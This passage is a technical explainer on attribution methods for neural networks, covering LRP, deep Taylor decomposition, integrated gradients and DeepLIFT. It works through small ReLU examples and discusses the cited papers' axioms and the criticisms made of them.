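In the threshold neuron at (2, 1), the parts of the pre-activation are 2, 1 and −1. The bias alone would produce ReLU(−1) = 0, so the −1 is divided between the inputs. Two thirds of it goes to x1 and one third to x2, leaving 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2. In the saturating neuron at (1, 1), the parts inside the ReLU are −1, −1 and a bias of 1. The bias alone would produce 1, but the ReLU outputs 0, so the inputs together get −1, or −1/2 each. The output layer flips the sign, giving each input 1/2. The outer bias of 1 cancels the inner one, leaving no remainder.

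The rule makes the parts add up correctly for both neurons. This happens in a plain ReLU network because the bias part goes through the same computation as an input of all zeros, so it equals the score at the zero baseline and the attributions are complete. But an input's part can still depend on the other inputs. If x2 rises from 1 to 3 in the threshold neuron, x1's part rises from 4/3 to 8/5.

Yang and colleagues consider setting the proportions from the signed parts, as above, or from their absolute values. With signed parts, the attribution to a phrase is the sum of the attributions to its words, and they prove that no other weighting has this property. But the proportions become very large when the parts nearly cancel. Absolute values keep the proportions between 0 and 1, but the attributions then depend on how the user groups the words. In their experiments, they switch to absolute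 values when the signed version becomes unstable.

To test the method, they deleted the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label dropped. Reallocating the biases increased this drop from 48.9 to 57.7 on one set of film reviews and from 81.6 to 87.1 on another. In translation, where they deleted four tokens, it increased only from 67.0 to 68.0, slightly below the 68.8 they got from leaving out one token at a time. The gain on reviews is substantial, but they had to replace the model's GELU with ReLU to apply the method.

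### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, looks quite different from a gradient at first. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 as a way of passing the score backward through the network, so that each layer divides up what it receives. The quantity passed back is called relevance, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Give the output neuron a relevance equal to the score.
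2. Divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs, in proportion to what each contributed to the pre-activation.
3. Add up what each neuron in the lower layer receives, and repeat until the network's inputs are reached.

The contribution of input i to neuron j is the input times its weight. With z for the neuron's pre-activation, the epsilon rule sets

relevance passed from j to i = (input i × weight) / (z + ε × sign of z) × relevance of j

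The small number ε prevents division by almost zero. It also absorbs a little relevance, so the total is exact only as ε goes to 0. The bias counts as one of the contributions, and its share of the relevance is not passed back any further.

In the two-layer example at (2, 1, 3), the output neuron has a relevance of 1. It receives 3 from x3 and −2 from the first neuron, so its pre-activation is 1. With ε = 0, x3 gets a relevance of 3/1 × 1 = 3 and the first neuron gets −2. The first neuron receives 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from its bias, so its pre-activation is 2. Its relevance is therefore split into 2/2 × (−2) = −2 for x1, −1 for x2 and 1 for the bias.

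These are the same numbers as in the frozen network. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that they always match in ReLU networks. A neuron's relevance contains its output as a factor, because its contribution to the next layer is its output times a weight. The rule then divides by the neuron's pre-activation when it splits this relevance among the neuron's inputs. For an active ReLU, the output and the pre-activation are equal, so they cancel, leaving the input times the weights along the path. An inactive ReLU outputs 0, so it contributes nothing and receives no relevance, just as its gradient is 0. The epsilon rule with a vanishing ε is therefore the same as gradient times input and fails in the same ways, giving 2 and 1 for the threshold neuron and 0 and 0 for the saturating one.

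Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions s. They showed that the epsilon rule is the input times a modified gradient, in which s(z)/z replaces the slope of s at each neuron. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the gate is on and both 0 when it is off. For GELU they differ: at z = 1, the ratio is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio is enormous near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the method then fails to give meaningful attributions. The modified gradient is convenient to compute, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to transformers.

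The two methods can give very different results in modern image networks. Gibaru and Nyiri found a rank correlation of only 0.12 between them on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses GELU and normalization layers. In the blurring test, relevance propagation scored 0.216 and gradient times input scored 0.063.

### Other relevance rules

People who use LRP often deliberately choose rules that differ from gradient times input. The z+ rule divides relevance only among positive contributions. Sarpong and Commey describe the gamma rule as keeping negative contributions but amplifying positive ones. They add that practitioners often combine several rules, one for each group of layers.

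For the threshold neuron, the z+ rule ignores the bias of −1 and splits the output of 2 in the ratio 2 to 1, giving 4/3 and 2/3. Yang and colleagues' rule gives the same values, but only in this example. In the saturating neuron, the hidden ReLU outputs 0, so it has no positive contribution and the z+ rule assigns the whole output to the outer bias. In the two-layer example, x3 gets the full output of 1, while x1 and x2 get 0, although both lowered the output.

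The z+ rule can assign credit to an input that has no effect. In the network ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the first input cancels out. At (1, 1), the output is 1, and the two positive contributions are 1 each, so x1 gets half the credit. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that some relevance rules have this weakness.

On VGG-16, the z+ rule, which scored 0.431 in the blurring test, left only 16% of the score to the biases. But Gibaru and Nyiri also compared the maps for the most likely and second most likely classes. Under the z+ rule, the two maps ranked the pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for gradient times input. A map like this may show where the object is without showing why the network scored one class above another. The blurring test doesn't detect this problem, because any map that covers the object scores well.

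Under rules like z+, changing the class, or even randomizing the last layer, hardly changes the relevance map. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) describes the cause, which Sixt and others had identified in 2020. Each backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. The product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix that produces the same map from any starting relevance, apart from its overall scale.

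### The deep Taylor decomposition

Users need a basis for choosing among the many LRP rules. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that this choice had been mainly heuristic and offered a theory to guide it.

The theory starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a linear function. Choose a root point r, an input at which the score is 0. Then

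score at x ≈ sum over inputs of (slope at r) × (x − r)

Each term of the expansion belongs to one input. For a picture of a building, a good root point would be the same picture with the building blurred out. Finding a root point for a whole network is difficult, and the approximation can be poor, so Montavon and colleagues apply the expansion to one neuron at a time. They write each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below, find a root point for that function, and pass the terms back to that layer.

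The root point determines the rule. For the threshold neuron at (2, 1), every point on the line x1 + x2 = 1 is a candidate, if we take the slopes from the active side of the kink:

| Root point | How to reach it from (2, 1) | Part for x1 | Part for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Go to the nearest point on the line | 1 | 1 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | Shrink both inputs in proportion | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | Change only x1 | 2 | 0 |

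All three splits add up to 2. The second is the z+ rule. Montavon and colleagues ask that relevances add up to the score and never be negative, and all three splits meet both conditions. They acknowledge that these conditions settle little, since giving the entire score to the first pixel would also meet them. They leave the choice to the algorithm, and choose root points mainly according to which values a layer's inputs can take. Ancona and colleagues object to ruling out negative relevance, because inputs did count against the predicted class in the tasks they tested.

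Sixt and Landgraf found a deeper problem in the theory itself. The expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, and they prove that applying the expansion layer by layer doesn't relax this condition. The saturating neuron can't meet this condition at (1, 1), because the surrounding region has an output of 1 everywhere and so contains no root point. Montavon and colleagues had suggested keeping biases at or below zero so that the origin would be a root point. The threshold neuron has such a bias, and its output at the origin is 0, but its slope there is also 0, so the origin is outside the input's linear region.

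The paper then considers root points that do satisfy the condition. If each root point stays fixed as the input moves slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point. This is gradient times input with the root point replacing zero as the baseline. If the root points move with the input, the formula also depends on how fast they move. The theory barely restricts this rate, so one can choose it to justify any attribution.

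They also checked where the usual rules put their root points, using 1,000 random inputs to a small random three-layer network. Every rule placed some root points outside the input's region. Under one rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.9% gave exactly the same output as the input, so those points couldn't explain any difference in the score. A tiny, untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Deeper networks tend to have many more regions, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller there.

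The heatmaps may still be useful, but this removes a reason that advocates of LRP often gave for trusting them. In 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri offered another foundation by proving that each of the common rules is the unique solution to an optimization problem. The problem is to find the flow of relevance that loses nothing between layers and divides relevance at each neuron in given proportions. The theorem takes those proportions as given, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that it neither selects the right ones nor guarantees that the result is faithful to the network.

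## Integrated gradients

At (1, 1), gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs of the saturating neuron because the output is flat there, even though the output rose between the baseline and (1, 1). Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the slopes along the whole path from the baseline, not just those at the end point.

### The formula

Draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At a fraction t of the way along it, each input has completed the same fraction t of its change. The attribution to input i is its total change times the average slope of the score f in that input along the line:

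attribution to xi = (xi − xi′) × ∫₀¹ (slope of f in xi at the point x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

If we cut the line into short steps, the score is nearly linear over each one, so each input contributes roughly the score's slope with respect to that input times the input's change. Integrated gradients adds up these contributions over all the steps.

For a ReLU network, integrated gradients can be computed exactly in a finite number of steps, because the line from the baseline to the input passes through finitely many linear regions. Within each region the gates are fixed, so the change in score splits exactly among the inputs. Gradient times input uses only the gate states at the input, whereas integrated gradients uses the gate states in every region along the line. The two methods agree when the baseline is zero and the network has no biases, because no gate then switches along the line.

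### Why the attributions add up

Let h(t) be the score at the fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

h′(t) = sum over inputs of (xi − xi′) × (slope of f in xi)

We integrate both sides from t = 0 to t = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes h(1) − h(0), which is the score minus the baseline score. The right side becomes the sum of the attributions, so integrated gradients is complete.

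In a ReLU network, h can have kinks where gates switch, and it has no slope at those points. If the kinks are isolated, we can cut the line at each one and apply the theorem to every piece. The changes over the pieces add up to h(1) − h(0) because the output of a ReLU network is continuous.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, prove completeness for functions that can't change faster than some fixed rate, which include ReLU networks. They point out that the weaker condition used by Sundararajan and colleagues, that the score be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere, isn't quite enough. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample in calculus, climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

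The proof also requires that the line not run along a kink. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink of max(x1, x2), where the function has no slope in either input. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so the result depends on how the programmer wrote the function. All the credit goes to x2 if it is written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and to x1 if it is written as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. Replacing ReLU with a slightly smoothed version gives each input half the credit.

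### The two neurons

For the threshold neuron at (2, 1), the line consists of the points (2t, t), and the pre-activation is 3t − 1. The gate switches on when t = 1/3, at the point (2/3, 1/3). Both slopes are 0 before that and 1 afterwards, so each averages 2/3. The attributions are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 for x1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for x2, which add up to 2.

For the saturating neuron at (1, 1), the ReLU's pre-activation is 1 − 2t, so the ReLU is active until t = 1/2. The output has slope 1 in each input up to that point and is flat afterwards, so each input gets an attribution of 1/2.

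In the two-layer example ReLU(x3 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)) at (2, 1, 3), the first gate again switches on at t = 1/3, and the second is on along the whole path. The attributions are −4/3, −2/3 and 3, which add up to the output, 1. Gradient times input gave −2, −1 and 3 and left 1 to the bias. Integrated gradients assigns nothing to the biases, because they are the same at the baseline and at the input.

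For a single neuron, the slope of the output with respect to each input is that input's weight times a factor shared by all the inputs. Integrated gradients therefore divides the change in output in proportion to each input's weight times its change. For both example neurons, this gives the same attributions as Yang and colleagues' rule for sharing out the bias. As with that rule, the attribution to x1 depends on x2 and doesn't match the effect of removing x1.

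Integrated gradients can also change abruptly when the input changes slightly. For the bias-free neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) with a zero baseline, the attributions are 1.01 and −1 at (1.01, 1), but 0 and 0 at (0.99, 1), because the whole line from the baseline to the input moves from one side of the kink at x1 = x2 to the other. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that integrated gradients can be this sensitive for ReLU networks in general, but not when there is a limit on how fast the slopes can change.

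Integrated gradients can still help find faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbors. The researchers examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

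### How many steps

For most networks, the integral has no convenient closed form, so software averages the slopes at m points along the line, usually t = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With m = 1 and a zero baseline, this is gradient times input. For the threshold neuron, m = 10 gives contributions of 1.4 and 0.7, which add up to 2.1 instead of 2. With m = 100, the sum is 2.01.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) supports this check by proving that, for smooth scores, the error in the sum equals the error in approximating the integral of h′.

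But errors in individual attributions can cancel in the sum. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, note that the error in the sum is therefore only a lower bound on the total error. They measured it for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs:

| Steps | Relative error, evenly spaced | Relative error, optimized spacing |
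|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Even 128 steps did not meet the 5% target. The slopes changed fastest about a tenth of the way from the black baseline, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognize. Swain and Singhi therefore placed more of the points in that stretch, which helped most when the total number of points was small.

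The number of steps needed varies a lot between networks. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), the error was below 1% of the change in output at the smallest number of steps tried, on 1,012 images from one class. *XU-RS* (2026) used between 512 and 2,048 points for each of 128 reference inputs to a language model. For piecewise-linear networks, an algorithm can find every region boundary on the line and compute the integral exactly, but Swain and Singhi put the number of gradient computations this takes at about 14,000 per image for large models.

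### The choice of path

More steps bring the result closer to the integral along the straight line, but the completeness proof doesn't require a straight line. On any path from the baseline to the input, we can multiply each input's slope by its change in each small step and add up the products. The chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus still apply, so the total is the score minus the baseline score. Sundararajan and colleagues call attribution methods of this kind path methods.

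Two simple alternatives change one input at a time. If x1 changes first in the threshold neuron, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 2, then from 1 to 2 as x2 goes from 0 to 1, so each input gets a contribution of 1. If x2 changes first, the output stays at 0 until x1 starts to change, so x1 gets the full contribution of 2.

| Path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) | Where the gate switches on | Part for x1 | Part for x2 |
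|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | (2/3, 1/3) | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| x2 first, then x1 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

These are the same three splits that the deep Taylor decomposition gave for three different root points, and for the same reason. The neuron's output is constant until the gate switches on and linear afterwards, so each input's part is the amount that input changes after the gate switches on. If neither input ever decreases along the path, the gate must switch on somewhere between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the part for x1 can be anything from 1 to 2.

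The path decides which input gets the joint term, which is 1 for the threshold neuron at (2, 1). The path that moves x1 first gives it to x2, and the path that moves x2 first gives it to x1. The straight line gives a third of it to x1 and two thirds to x2. For any score with two inputs, x1's parts on the two one-at-a-time paths differ by exactly the value of the four-point test. If the score is additive, every path therefore gives the same answer. (Shapley values average over all the orders in which the inputs can move.)

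Lerma and Lucas illustrate this geometrically with the product x1 × x2. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the contribution of x1 is the area under the path and that of x2 is the area above it. The two areas always add up to the unit square, so bending the path moves credit from one input to the other.

### The choice of baseline

The split depends on the baseline as well as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the score is near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole score. More than one baseline can meet this condition, and the resulting splits can differ. The threshold neuron outputs 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but straight lines from these baselines to (2, 1) give the splits (4/3, 2/3), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

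They therefore also ask that the baseline contain no signal. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but it would be a poor baseline because the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. A black picture and random noise both contain no signal, so this condition doesn't determine a single baseline. For text they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any actual word, and they justify it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

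Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any input that equals its baseline value, because the formula multiplies by xi − xi′. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets in which integrated gradients marks the jets as unimportant, although they are what the network is classifying.

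One remedy is to average over several baselines, such as a black picture and a white one, or a sample of training images. The attributions then add up to the score minus the average baseline score. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines on the line, which changes the total in the same way. With baselines spread evenly along the line, the threshold neuron's attributions become 8/9 and 4/9. They add up to 4/3, which is the neuron's output of 2 minus its average output along the line, 2/3.

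Another remedy is to choose a baseline that suits the task. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that all the attribution falls on the causally relevant inputs of a medical record if the baseline has a neutral prediction and differs from the record only in those inputs. This follows directly from the factor xi − xi′. But constructing such a baseline requires already knowing which inputs are relevant.

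### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues did not think experiments could settle which attribution method was best. Every test they could think of mixed up faults in the method with faults in the network and effects of altering the data. They argued from axioms instead, meaning properties that any reasonable method should have. Besides completeness, they list these:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. If the score doesn't depend on a feature at all, it gets zero. (Later papers call this second part the dummy axiom.)
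- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- **Linearity.** The attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two inputs never changes the score, and the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Gradient times input violates the first part of sensitivity on a saturating neuron with one input. The z+ relevance rule violates both the dummy axiom and implementation invariance on ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), because it assigns relevance to x1 even though x1 cancels out. Integrated gradients satisfies all the axioms, except when the line it integrates along runs along a kink.

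Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed a kind of uniqueness for integrated gradients. First, path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. They took this from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. Second, the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry. Roughly, the proof is that if two inputs start and end at the same values but one is ahead of the other on part of the path, they get unequal credit for a score that behaves like their product there.

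### What was wrong with the uniqueness claim

Both steps have gaps, and Lerma and Lucas found the one in the second. Symmetry applies only to inputs with equal values and equal baselines, so it doesn't restrict the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1). They construct a family of paths that are straight whenever two inputs match in this way and curved otherwise. For the threshold neuron, their construction gives the curve x1 = t + t², x2 = t², which is compatible with the symmetry axiom. The gate switches on at (3/4, 1/4), and the attributions are 5/4 and 3/4. Lerma and Lucas admit that the construction is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to straight lines.

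The first step has a more basic problem. Friedman's theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A network's score can fall as an input increases, and attributions can be negative, so Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that the theorem doesn't carry over. They show that the claim is false, because paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. For example, a path for the threshold neuron could lower x2 to −2, raise x1 to 3 and then go straight to (2, 1). The gate switches on at (3, −2), so x1 gets 2 − 3 = −1 and x2 gets 1 + 2 = 3. The total is right, but x1 gets negative credit even though increasing it never lowers the output.

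Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if moving any input from its baseline value toward its actual value never lowers the score. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly the averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. These still include both one-at-a-time paths, the straight line, and every mixture of them.

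In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) prove that several stronger sets of axioms do single out integrated gradients. The first set applies to methods that use a single path without doubling back, and it adds scale invariance to symmetry. Scale invariance means that changing an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change its attribution. We can therefore rescale every input that differs from its baseline so that it runs from 0 to 1. These inputs now have equal values and equal baselines, so symmetry forces them to move together along a diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from the baseline to the input, which rules out Lerma and Lucas's curves.

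The second set of axioms, which does not assume a path, combines completeness, linearity, scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity with proportionality. Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the inputs' values if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. The threshold neuron is such a score, so proportionality and completeness alone give attributions of 4/3 and 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality makes more sense for investors in the same fund than for the inputs of a network.

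The third set replaces proportionality and scale invariance with a comparison of slopes. If one score's slope in one input never exceeds another score's slope in another input, the first input's attribution per unit of change can't exceed the second's. The threshold neuron's slopes in x1 and x2 are always equal, so both inputs must get the same attribution per unit of change, which again gives 4/3 and 2/3.

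The fourth set of conditions applies to smooth functions and starts with how a method divides products of powers among the inputs. For x1¹⁰⁰ × x2 at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of the score and x2 1/101, in proportion to their exponents, while Shapley values give each half. Integrated gradients is the only method that divides all such products in proportion to the exponents and whose attributions for increasingly accurate polynomial approximations of a function approach its attributions for the function itself.

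These theorems are correct, but each needs an axiom that someone could reasonably reject. In the threshold neuron, x1 can exceed the threshold alone and x2 can't, so it isn't obvious that they should get equal credit per unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and note that no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property.

### Letting the network or the data choose the path

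Some newer methods choose the path by a rule instead of always taking the straight line. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path chosen to avoid steep slopes, so the path depends on the network. The method therefore generally loses linearity, because two networks and their sum can have three different paths. Its attributions are also hard to compute accurately. In Swain and Singhi's tests, the relative error fell only from 0.786 at 16 steps to 0.612 at 128.

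Salek and Enguehard also choose paths that avoid steep slopes, and they justify this with a new axiom that the absolute values of the attributions must add up to the absolute change in score. The axiom is meant to rule out large positive and negative attributions that cancel. They state a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom exactly when it is a shortest path, with length measured by how much the score changes along it. But the linear score 3 + 2x1 − x2 is a counterexample. At (4, 1), every path from (0, 0) gives attributions of 8 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 9, while the score changes by only 7. The straight line is a shortest path in their sense, because the score rises steadily along it, yet it violates the axiom. The axiom therefore rules out the exact split of a linear score, the one case where that split is beyond dispute.

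With a black baseline, the pixels in their black jets are black at both ends of the path. A path method can credit these pixels only if it brightens them and then darkens them again, because a pixel that stays black throughout gets no credit. Non-decreasing positivity was introduced to exclude paths that reverse direction in this way.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) deliberately gives up the dummy axiom. Its path follows the causal links between inputs, so an input that the network ignores can get credit for influencing one that it uses. A doctor may want to know about such influences in a patient, but the resulting scores no longer split up what the network computes from its inputs.

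*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic treatment. It proves that once the path is fixed, the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms is to multiply slopes by changes and add up the products, so only the path is left to choose. Zhang and colleagues choose it by training a generative model that turns random noise into realistic images while moving the points as little as possible on average. Running the model backward from an image produces both a baseline and a path. In the ideal case these paths are straight, and the method becomes integrated gradients with a different baseline for each image. The user still has to choose the noise distribution and the measure of how far points move, and the paper presents the result as one principled option rather than the correct path.

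## DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients uses the network's slopes at many points between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed, runs the network only on the baseline and the input. It compares each neuron's outputs in these two runs to get average slopes, then passes the slopes backward through the network in a single sweep. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as integrated gradients for the two example neurons, but the two methods can disagree in deeper networks.

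### Differences and multipliers

The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on the baseline and record the pre-activation and output of every neuron.
2. Run the network on the input and subtract the recorded values. Each result is a difference, written Δ.
3. At each operation in the network, divide the operation's Δ among its inputs. An input's share divided by that input's own Δ is its multiplier.
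4. Chain the multipliers backward from the score. The attribution of a network input is its chained multiplier times its Δ.

A multiplier resembles a slope, but it covers a finite step instead of an infinitely small one. The formula for chaining multipliers also has the same form as the one for slopes:

multiplier from x to the score = sum over hidden neurons h of (multiplier from x to h) × (multiplier from h to the score)

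Shrikumar and colleagues adopt this formula as a definition and prove that it keeps the attributions complete. If we multiply both sides by Δx and add over all the inputs, the terms Δx × (multiplier from x to h) for each hidden neuron h add up to Δh, because step 3 divides the whole of Δh. The total is therefore the sum of Δh × (multiplier from h to the score) over the hidden neurons, which is the change in the score. The same argument works for every additional layer.

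The user chooses a baseline only for the network's inputs, because running that baseline through the network determines the baseline value of every neuron. The biases are the same for the baseline and the actual input, so they cancel in every difference and receive no attribution.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

Step 3 needs a rule for each kind of operation. For a weighted sum, the Linear rule makes each multiplier equal to the weight. For an activation function, the Rescale rule uses

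multiplier = (change in output) / (change in pre-activation)

An activation function has only one input, so completeness requires its multiplier to be the function's average slope between the baseline pre-activation and the actual one. If the two are almost equal, dividing by their difference becomes unstable, and the software can use the ordinary slope instead.

In the threshold neuron at (2, 1), the pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/3. The attributions are 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. In the saturating neuron at (1, 1), the pre-activation inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. The minus signs before and after the ReLU cancel, so each input's attribution is 1/2.

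DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly on every network with one hidden layer. Along a straight line from the baseline to the input, each hidden neuron's pre-activation changes at a constant rate, so the neuron's average slope along the line equals its change in output divided by its change in pre-activation. The score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, and both methods add up the neurons' attributions with the same weights.

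The Rescale rule also removes the jump that a bias causes in gradient times input. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, the rule attributes the whole output, 0.01, to x. Attributions can still jump when a neuron's pre-activation at the baseline is exactly zero. This happens for ReLU(x1 − x2) with a zero baseline, where the Rescale rule gives the same attributions as integrated gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the value before a final softmax or sigmoid. A sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x1 + x2, which is 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0). At (100, 0) the output is almost 1, and x1 gets an attribution of about 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is still almost 1, but the two inputs share the 0.5, so x1 gets only about 0.25 even though its value is the same. If we explain the value before the sigmoid instead, x1 gets 100 in both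 cases. For classifiers with a softmax, they also suggest subtracting an input's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class, because raising every class's value by the same amount doesn't change the softmax.

### Why two layers give different answers

With two layers of ReLUs, average slopes no longer combine correctly. Take

y = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1)

at (3, 1), with a zero baseline. The output rises from 0 to 2. The first neuron's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The second neuron's pre-activation also rises from −1 to 2, and its multiplier is 2/3 as well. DeepLIFT therefore gives x1 an attribution of 3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/3, and x2 an attribution of 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

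Integrated gradients follows the points (3t, t) from t = 0 to t = 1. The first gate turns on at t = 1/3 and the second at t = 1/2. The output's slope in each input is 0 until both gates are on and 1 after that, so each slope averages 1/2. Multiplying by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 3/2 and 1/2.

The input x2 passes through only one ReLU, yet the methods also assign it different contributions. DeepLIFT averages the second neuron's slope evenly over the range of its pre-activation, from −1 to 2, and two thirds of that range is above zero. But on the straight line, the pre-activation rises at a rate of 1 until the first gate turns on and at a rate of 4 afterwards, so it stays below zero for half of the line.

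For x1, another problem is that the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. The first gate is on for two thirds of the line and the second for half. Multiplying these fractions gives 1/3, but both gates are on together for half the line, because the first is always on when the second is.

Both splits add up to 2, but neither gives the effect of removing an input. Removing x1 lowers the output by 2, and removing x2 lowers it by 1, as in the threshold neuron.

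### One slope for each nonlinearity

Ancona and colleagues showed that several attribution methods are the same calculation with a different slope at each activation function. Every method multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from an input to the score, adds up the paths, and multiplies the sum by the input or by its change from the baseline. In the table, s is the activation function, z the pre-activation on the input, and z′ the pre-activation on the baseline:

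| Method | Slope used | Threshold neuron at (2, 1) | Saturating neuron at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slope of s at z | 1 | 0 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon rule | s(z) / z | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (s(z) − s(z′)) / (z − z′) | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Integrated gradients uses the true slopes at every point on the line, multiplies them along each path, and only then takes the average.

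For a ReLU network, this makes DeepLIFT a version of freezing. Gradient times input freezes each gate at 0 or 1, while the Rescale rule freezes it at the fraction of the range between the pre-activation's baseline and actual values in which the gate is on. The resulting linear network matches the original network's output at both the baseline and the input. Its attributions still depend on all the inputs together, because the fractions depend on them.

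If the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, every baseline pre-activation is 0. The average slope of a ReLU from 0 to z is then its gate, so DeepLIFT gives the same result as gradient times input. Its advantage over that method therefore depends entirely on biases or a nonzero baseline.

The framework also makes DeepLIFT easy to program, because a developer only has to replace the slope of each activation function in ordinary backpropagation. When Ancona and colleagues compared attributions with the effects of removing inputs, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients scored almost the same, except on a network that multiplies its own activations together. DeepLIFT required much less computation.

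### Products and maxima

Multiplication breaks completeness if the software uses ordinary slopes for it. Ancona and colleagues' example is

ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2)

At (3, 1), the factors are 2 and 1, so the output is 2. The ordinary slope of a product in one factor is the value of the other, so the slope is 1 in the first factor and 2 in the second. The first ReLU has a multiplier of 2/3, so x1 gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2. The second has a multiplier of 1, so x2 gets 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. These attributions add up to 4, twice the output. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2, the correct total.

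Each factor gets credit for the whole product. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT already fixed this by using the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values as the multiplier. Here the averages are 1 for the first factor and 1/2 for the second, so x1 and x2 each get 1. Ancona and colleagues tested DeepLIFT without this rule on LSTMs, recurrent networks whose internal gates multiply signals. Their finding therefore counts against that formulation, but it doesn't prove that no version of DeepLIFT can handle products.

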